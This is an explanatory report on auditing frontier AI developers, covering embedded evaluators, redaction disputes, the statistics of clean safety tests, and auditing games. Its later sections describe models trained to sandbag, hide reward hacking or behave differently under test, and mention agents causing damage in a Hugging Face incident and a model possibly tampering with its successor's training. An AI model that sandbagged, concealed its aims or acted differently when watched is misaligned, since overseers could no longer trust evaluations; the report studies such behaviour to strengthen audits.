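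White-box access helps partly because it makes attacks more efficient. A black-box attacker has to guess, read the answer and guess again. An attacker with the model's parameters can calculate which small changes to a request would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, make them and repeat. An attack that fails even with this advantage is better evidence of safety than a failed attack by guesswork. Casper, Ezell and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, code, data and the company's own test results.

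Their argument shows that a black-box audit can miss serious faults, but not how many more an auditor would find with deeper access. Researchers have since run experiments on that question.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that the timing of access matters too. Until recently, it reports, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. Even complete white-box access to that checkpoint would not have revealed the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Still, the Hugging Face case supports it, because OpenAI's agents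 did the damage during a test.

### The four assurance levels

An auditor with wide access may still be unsure, because a company can falsify what it shows or hold something back. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) around this problem. The lowest level is an audit of one system over a limited period, and the highest involves continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception. Auditors seeking more assurance get more access, which at the higher levels may include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews.

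At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Tarn's auditor could rerun the 2,000 questions and confirm the refusal rate for the version Tarn supplied, but would have to take Tarn's word that customers get the same version. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. An auditor at this level may have to take a lot on trust. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and it warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

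At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risk across the whole company. Tarn's auditor might search server records for an unguarded version that nobody had mentioned. A clean opinion would cover Tarn's practices as well as one model, although it could still be wrong if Tarn had altered the records. AAL-2 was proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

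At AAL-3, the auditor would leave fewer assumptions unchecked and cover all the relevant systems, procedures and risks. It might, for example, take records directly from Tarn's computers instead of accepting copies prepared by Tarn's staff. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to change the conclusion, including a secret model on computers Tarn had not disclosed.

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and called for research and pilots to make them workable at a reasonable cost. Some of the tools they have in mind are new, such as using AI to analyse records too sensitive for an auditor to read directly. Proving that a set of records is complete is also much harder than checking the records in it.

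A calculation with invented figures shows why the higher levels deal with deception. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Tarn has a serious fault, and that an auditor with black-box access would find 30 per cent of such faults. A clean result then lowers the chance of a fault only to about 7 per cent (0.07/0.97). If access to files and staff raises the detection rate to 90 per cent, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to about 1 per cent (0.01/0.91).

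Now suppose that half of the companies with a serious fault would doctor their files well enough to fool the auditor. The detection rate falls to 45 per cent, and the chance of a fault after a clean audit is almost 6 per cent (0.055/0.955). Most of the benefit of the extra access is lost. More files of the same kind would not restore it, because the company could doctor those too, so the auditor would need information that the company can't control.

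### Objections to opening the files

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An auditor with a copy of the weights is a second target for thieves, and probably an easier one than the developer. METR had two security incidents in 2026, which METR (2026) describes as near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

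It is safest for the model's weights to stay on the developer's machines. In a controlled computing environment, the auditor sends a program to those machines, which run it on the model and return only the results. The auditor can then measure activity inside the model without holding a copy of it. But the developer operates the machines, so the auditor still has to trust that the developer ran the program on the right model.

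Trade secrets are harder to protect because an auditor can remember them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They note that companies already share secrets, under careful terms, with financial auditors, potential buyers and testers who try to break into their systems.

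Evaluators also restrict information within their own organisations. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating that model can see its answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR warns that even denying access to a model can help outsiders work out who does have it. METR also tells its staff to use only public information when they comment on developers, which limits what some of the people who know most about a company's safety can say about it.

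Some details, such as a working method for making a pathogen more infectious, are too dangerous to share with a whole audit team. A developer can show them to a few specialists in a secure room, and the specialists can report whether the model's help was accurate without repeating any of it.

Users' conversations raise a privacy problem, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. An auditor could work with conversations stripped of names, or ask for counts instead of text. Brundage and colleagues also propose AI-written summaries of material that a company can't share directly. But if the developer's own model writes the summaries, the auditor is relying on the system under audit. Using a different model and checking a random sample of the summaries by hand would reduce that risk.

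### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much broader kind of access. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face incident had also persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

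Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators come first because otherwise no one could confirm that a company had slowed down. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever other companies did.

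He also conceded that publishing more documents would not solve the problem. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he said (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

The evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

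Critics doubted that people in this position would stay independent. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators with a badge and a desk would go to staff drinks on Fridays, make friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The comparison with banks doesn't remove this worry, because a bank supervisor works for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators.

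The redaction terms also drew criticism. Chiodo thought that a company that reserves the right to withhold things has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo goes too far if he means that evaluators should be able to publish everything, since some of what they see would help thieves or rival developers. Edwards's objection is harder to answer, because "proprietary" covers almost anything a company knows and others don't, and under these terms Anthropic decides what it covers.

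### The first embedded assessments

Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture to evaluate and attack its models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic is paying Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better.

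In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The six-person team had company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine.

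METR published its first large assessment from this work on 5 November. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, starting on 12 August, a month before the essay. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

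Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and its contract let it disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

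This result partly supports Edwards. Keeping research methods from other developers protects Anthropic's commercial position, even if it also slows a dangerous race. But Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing the uncomfortable finding about the early-warning threshold. Readers can see what METR concluded and roughly what is missing. That is much better than an unexplained gap, but they still have to take METR's word for how the evidence supports the conclusion.

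Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. Cancelling a check, like redacting its result, lets a company keep a finding out of the report. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Brundage and colleagues would require a cooling-off period before an auditor could move to a developer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The pressures that Chiodo and Edwards described are real, though none of this shows that METR softened a finding.

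Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar pledge on the day of Amodei's essay. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each assessor what its evaluation needs, which may include checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with researchers. METR, for example, will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Access limited to a task may be enough to check a known claim, but an employee can also come across a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

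Apollo's contract also bars it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A company can reasonably object to publishing one employee's mistaken remark. But if an employee told Apollo about an unrecorded decision to cancel a test, OpenAI could keep the account out of the report by declining to confirm it.

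### Minimum terms

The contracts differ because no common rules exist. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a minimum set for assessing whether models secretly work against their developers. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. To address this, Apollo proposes organising the work around the developer's own safety claims. The evaluator tries to verify or disprove these claims, then reports publicly on them.

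Apollo's pilot at OpenAI follows this design. It tests four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. An evaluator who saw only the final model could partly test the second claim but could barely test the third. Writing the claims down first makes it easier to argue for access, because a company that refuses to share its logs of internal use can't expect an auditor to give an opinion on what its models did there.

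This approach can miss a developer's worst problem, because the developer may not make a claim about it. Evaluators therefore also need some freedom to investigate beyond the developer's claims, and employee-like access is the best way to give them that. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators one of five elements of future US legislation. Unlike a voluntary contract, a law could take the decision about access away from the company.

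### Too little time and too few people

Access is of limited use to auditors who don't have enough time. If outsiders receive a model shortly before release, they have to learn how it works, run their tests and investigate odd results while the company waits to sell it. If they find a serious fault in the final week, they also come into conflict with everyone who has planned for the launch. Evaluators embedded in the company can start during training, when the model is easier to change.

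Audit teams are still small. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or a little over six person-months. Apollo plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months, or up to 24 person-months. Both projects examine a limited set of questions, so an audit of a whole developer would need considerably more work.

Finding those people is difficult because the work covers so many fields. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team, because it can't audit the roles it doesn't cover. A biologist can't judge whether the weights are secure, and a security engineer may not recognise a bad test of pathogen knowledge. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors to fill such gaps.

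Companies currently rely heavily on the same few organisations. METR has done assessments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and ran its early 2026 pilot with four developers at once. A mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about several companies. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build more capacity. That should help, but experienced auditors take time to train, and the first Illinois audits are due to begin in 2028.

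## How much can tests prove about a model?

Even an auditor with full access and plenty of time can run only a limited number of tests. Suppose Tarn retrains its model after the twelve failures in its 2,000-question test, then sends it 3,000 new requests for help with weapons, and the model refuses them all. How much this proves depends on simple arithmetic and on several assumptions that are often false.

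### The arithmetic of a clean test

If the model fails on a share p of requests and the trials are independent, the chance that all n trials come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than that, fewer than 5 in 100 such test runs would be clean. Statisticians therefore say that the rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. (This is different from a 95 per cent chance that the rate is that low, which would also depend on what one believed before the test.)

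Tarn's 3,000 clean trials put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent. Even a rate that low could mean many failures, because a popular product might handle ten million conversations a day, and some failures, such as dangerous medical advice, could come up in almost any of them.

| Clean trials | Failure rate is below | Daily failures still possible at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
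| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the same arithmetic to defend safety tests against critics who call them almost worthless. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 harmful requests. A model that fails once in 100 requests would pass all of them only 0.5 per cent of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. But a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass 59 per cent of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would pass 95 per cent of the time.

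The number of trials a regulator should want also depends on the stakes. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts out thinking the failure rate is equally likely to be at some worrying level or at half that level. This regulator would need 915 trials without a failure if the worrying level is 1 in 100, and about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. For the rarest dangers, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence.

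### What weakens the bound

The 3/n rule assumes that the testers notice every failure. Reading thousands of answers is tedious, so developers often use another AI model as the grader. If the grader catches only a share s of failures, the chance of recording a failure in any trial is ps, and the bound becomes 3/(ns). A grader that misses half of all failures doubles Tarn's bound to 0.2 per cent.

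Graders can do much worse than that. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. People who read one batch of its conversations found nine recurring problems, and the automated check had caught two of them. In another batch they confirmed 23 defects, none of which the check had caught. The samples are small, but a grader that caught two failures in nine would raise Tarn's bound to 0.45 per cent, and one that caught none would leave no bound. The check missed defects because the software that decided whether a conversation passed never used the AI grader's scores, even though the grader had often described the defects in its notes. An auditor can find this sort of fault by planting known failures and checking whether the final results flag them.

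Graders also raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct for both kinds of error. If the grader flags a share f of all answers, catches a share s of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share a of the good ones, the true failure rate is

(f − a)/(s − a)

Suppose the grader flags 1.2 per cent of answers, catches 90 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones. The true failure rate is about 0.22 per cent. But if the grader wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of the good answers, the true failure rate is about 0.78 per cent, more than three times as high. When failures are rare, correcting for the grader's errors therefore requires measuring those errors very precisely. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that such corrections become fragile as graders get worse, and that they can mislead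 when testers measure a grader's errors on one model and apply the result to another.

The trials may also resemble one another. Suppose Tarn's staff wrote 120 basic requests and made 25 versions of each. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the 3,000 trials contain less information than 3,000 unrelated ones. The usual rough correction, which Kaur recommends reporting, divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so Tarn's 3,000 trials count as about 880 unrelated ones and the bound rises to 0.34 per cent. If the versions always gave identical results, the trials would count as only 120, and the bound would be 2.5 per cent.

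The bound has only weakened so far, but it fails completely if people use the model in ways the tests don't represent, because a model can refuse every request in a test and still comply with a kind of request the test doesn't include. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is partly deliberate, since the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can easily check how accurate the imitation is.

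The rule also fails against an attacker who searches for a weakness instead of drawing requests at random. Kaur points out that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. If five independent red teams all fail, the same arithmetic shows only that a similar team would succeed less than 45 per cent of the time, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

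Red teams can still give much better evidence than a fixed list of questions if someone has measured how good they are. Suppose a team breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One failed attempt by this team cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. In Kaur's example, where a fixed benchmark has to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that, the same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts in a row without a failure. The developer can measure the team's skill by trying it on a model already known to have the fault. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers catch them.

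### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test that records only "refused" or "complied" loses useful information, because models choose their words partly at random and a request that fails once may succeed on the ten-thousandth attempt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without jailbreaks. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

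Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, use these small chances to predict failures that a test is too small to show. They estimate the chance p that each test request produces the harmful behaviour, take the ten requests with the highest chances, and convert each p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory suggests that, among the worst cases, this score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The line is fitted to those ten points and extended to the number of requests expected after release.

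Suppose that among Tarn's first 1,000 requests, the worst has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and the tenth worst has a 1 in a million chance. In powers of ten, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as requests become ten times rarer. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third each time requests become ten times rarer again. The worst of 10,000 requests would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. Tarn would probably see no failures in its test, yet it could forecast that someone will eventually find a request that produces a harmful answer fairly often.

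Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models, using AI-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, but some of the rest were far off. Across all the test sizes, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method.

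The forecasts depend on users sending the same mix of requests as the testers and on attackers not adapting. Most of the experiments also measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation, although a model can give the same help in many other words. The experiments checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, and a product that handles billions of requests would require extrapolating further. A forecast that failures will appear is therefore a good reason for a developer to delay, but a reassuring forecast is weaker evidence of safety because it could easily be one of the underestimates.

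The method also requires accurate estimates of very small probabilities, which can take thousands of attempts per request. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of attempts by altering the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often. They collect harmful answers from the altered model, then count each one according to how likely the original model would have been to give it. This lets them estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Their technique requires access to the model's weights, so an auditor with only black-box access couldn't use it.

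In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour without access to a model's internals. They start with randomly generated prompts, keep those with the worst results, create variations of them and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes at each of four successively harder thresholds, the behaviour at the last threshold has a probability of 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 trials, they estimated the probability of extremely long answers, which waste computing power but are far less dangerous than weapons advice. The estimates varied a lot with how the prompts were generated, and the researchers warn against treating them as rates of the behaviour in real use.

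### Why a capability score is a lower bound

A capability test shows the least that a model can do, because a poor result may only reflect poor testing. How close the score comes to the model's real ability depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about the test setup.

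In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), working mainly at AISI, measured how much better models performed when they had much larger budgets of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and could submit answers repeatedly. The first four rows of this table show the average gain from the larger budget.

| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in score |
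|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| 71 hacking tasks | – | 50 million | All ten models still improving at the limit |

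The last row poses the biggest problem for arguing that a model can't carry out cyberattacks, because the testers stopped before they found the models' limits. Newer models also tended to score higher at large budgets, so tests with a fixed small budget could miss more of each new generation's ability.

These gains may overstate what some attackers could achieve. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct, and in half of the main experiment they told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with that feedback and 9 without it. A hacker gets such feedback quickly because an attack either works or doesn't. A novice who follows a model's advice on growing a pathogen may need weeks to find out it was wrong.

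The software around a model can be as important as the budget. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds, which are programs that let a model plan, use tools and check its work. On the harder questions in GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools, which may explain some of the difference. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results contradicted this. Testers therefore can't assume that scaffolds will matter less as models improve.

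Neither study trained the models further on the tasks, which someone with the weights could do. An attacker might therefore get higher scores than either study reports.

No test can reach the limit of a model's abilities, so a critic can always ask the testers to try harder. A fair standard would match the testers' effort to what the people covered by the safety claim could do. Tarn's safety case concerns novices with less than $30,000, so its testers should be able to spend that much, use any tool the public can get, and work with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If the claim also covers a government that might steal the weights, the testers should train the model on the task as well. They should keep raising the budget until the scores level off or they have spent what the attacker could, and report the scores at every budget, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. A bad scaffold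 can also make scores level off, so the testers should try several scaffolds. The developer should leave a margin below the score that would worry it, because people will keep finding better methods after the release.

### Does the test measure what its name says?

A test can produce a precise score and still measure the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Kaur reviewed eight test suites that people cite as evidence of safety. One of them, XSTest, includes 250 harmless prompts and measures how often a model refuses them unnecessarily. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and a model could answer every question correctly and still help someone build a weapon. An auditor should therefore read some of a test's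 questions before accepting that it measures what its name suggests, and consider what else could produce a good score.

A model can also do well because the answers were in its training data. For example, the answers to the GAIA questions that Starace used are public. Starace planned to run a second set with secret answers but didn't, so the scores may be too high. This matters less for comparing scaffolds, since each model had seen the same material whichever scaffold it used. It would matter a great deal if a developer cited the score as a measure of ability. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep private collections of test questions. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to choose their own measures and protect them against gaming.

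Tests also become less useful as models improve, because a test can't show which model is more capable once all the leading ones score close to 100 per cent. Safety tests have a related problem when failures become rare. If one model fails on 1 per cent of harmful requests and another on 0.5 per cent, AdvBench would detect the difference only about 23 per cent of the time. Kaur calculates that a reliable comparison would need roughly 3,700 prompts for each model. If a developer announces a safer model after testing it on a few hundred prompts, the measured improvement may be due to chance.

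Small choices in how a test is run can also change its result. Angell and colleagues asked an AI model to reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. Rewording one request about making people feel inferior because of their gender raised the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from practically zero to about 1 in 670. The number of attempts can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6 per cent of requests harmfully when they gave only their most likely answers. After 10,000 attempts, Llama had answered 74 per cent harmfully at least once and Qwen 64 per cent.

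Even ordinary randomness affects a test that takes only one answer per prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B with different random settings. A single answer disagreed with the majority verdict for about 7.5 per cent of prompts. Taking three answers per prompt reduced this to 5 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, so the figures may not carry over to frontier models, but a developer can easily repeat its own tests to find out.

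### Correcting an overstated claim

Readers can make few of these corrections because developers leave out the numbers needed. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the results of similar prompts were correlated.

Even exact counts can mislead if the reader doesn't know what the developer counted. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, said that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. But the testers had collected five responses to each prompt, and the report didn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640. Users would care most about that number because responses are what they receive.

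Suppose Tarn wants to announce: "In 3,000 tests, our model never helped anyone make a weapon. This proves that it is safe." With invented but plausible details, an honest version might read:

> We sent version 4.2 of our model, with its filters on, 3,000 requests for help with biological weapons, and collected one answer to each. Our staff wrote 25 versions of each of 120 basic requests. An automated grader found no harmful answers. In a separate check, the grader caught 80 per cent of known harmful answers. Allowing for the answers it misses and for the similarity of the requests, we estimate with 95 per cent confidence that the model gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.43 per cent of requests like these. We don't know the rate for other kinds of request. The estimate also doesn't apply to people who change their approach after a refusal. We tested that separately with five red teams,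 and two obtained harmful answers within 40 hours.

After the corrections above, the 3,000 trials count as about 880, and 3/(880 × 0.8) is about 0.0043, or 0.43 per cent. An auditor could challenge that figure by checking the grader or writing new requests. The two red teams' successes show, without any statistics, that the model can help someone make a weapon, even though the first sentence of Tarn's announcement was true.

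## Can an auditor find what a model hides?

Counting clean trials works only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers. If Tarn's model refused weapons requests only when they looked like test questions, 3,000 refusals would not show how it treats customers, and more trials of the same kind would not help. A model can also score below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A sandbagging model might fail every question about pathogens and still be able to help a novice grow one.

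A model hides a trait, in this sense, if ordinary tests don't show it, even if the model has no plan to hide it. A developer might cause sandbagging by accident, for instance by botching an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge, or might train it in to fool evaluators. A sufficiently capable model might also sandbag to pursue its own aims.

### Auditing games

Nobody knows how often auditors miss hidden traits in real models, because there is no list of the traits they missed. Researchers therefore plant traits themselves and test whether auditors find them. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a trait and not to admit it, and other teams try to find the trait without being told what it is.

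In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading (reward hacking) and to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. One technique from that work has the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, because a model may reveal things when writing as the user that it has learned to withhold when writing as itself.

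Three out of four is encouraging, but a real auditor has to decide whether there is anything to find. The game didn't include harmless models designed to look suspicious, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would have wrongly flagged one.

### The UK sandbagging games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at AISI. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. To provoke false accusations, the red team also gave some models harmless odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models and the tests they underperformed on.

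In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, vary their instructions and examine their internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The percentages below are the team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% (missed) | 96% (caught) |
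| Oak | Sandbagging on a hacking test | 93% (caught) | 49% (missed) |
| Maple | Honest | 91% (wrongly accused) | 49% (cleared) |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% (wrongly accused) | 92% (wrongly accused) |
| Yew | Honest | 95% (wrongly accused) | 95% (wrongly accused) |

The blue team probably exaggerated some of these numbers, because it could win only by giving every sandbagging model at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging and every honest model at most 50 per cent. Even so, it got one model out of five right in the first phase, and reported that Cedar was the only one it would confidently deploy.

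Reading the answers misled the auditors about both Cedar, which was sandbagging, and Yew, which was honest. Cedar's wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes. Yew was a copy of a small model that the auditors already knew to be honest, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors found Yew suspicious because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. Varying the instructions was no more reliable. The team tried additions ranging from worked examples to Bible verses, and honest models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones.

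The best method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question and then run the test again. One example can be enough to bring out an ability the model already has, but it should do less for a model that lacks it. Cedar's scores jumped on several tests after this training. The auditors ran out of time before they could try it on the hacking test, the only one on which Oak underperformed. Taylor and colleagues later found that the method would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, and they think this would have exposed Oak.

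Training on one example also improved some honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on a test of difficult science questions, so the auditors went on accusing it of sandbagging. The training was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. An audit of dangerous capabilities often only needs to remove it, because if a model's score rises to a worrying level, it matters much less why the score was low before. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this training to remove any sandbagging. An outside auditor would need permission to train the model, and someone would have to supply a correct answer. Supplying one is awkward when the question is about making a pathogen more infectious, and impossible when no person or trusted model can do the task.

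Ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. The red team also directly trained the models to underperform, so the game resembles an audit of a dishonest developer more than a search for an accidental fault. Sandbagging that arose on its own could be easier to catch if the model discussed it in its written reasoning, or harder if the model resisted the extra training. The auditors' success also depended heavily on how hard the red team tried to fool them. In an earlier trial game, when the red team made only a token effort, the blue team accused no honest models, caught one of the two sandbaggers and had moderate suspicions about the other.

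### AuditBench

Games with human auditors are slow, and players cannot repeat one because they have learned the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent and trained 56 models for it to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally.

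The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses about what the model is hiding. The agent succeeds if any guess is right. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus giving the model raw text to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
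| Chat, plus writing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
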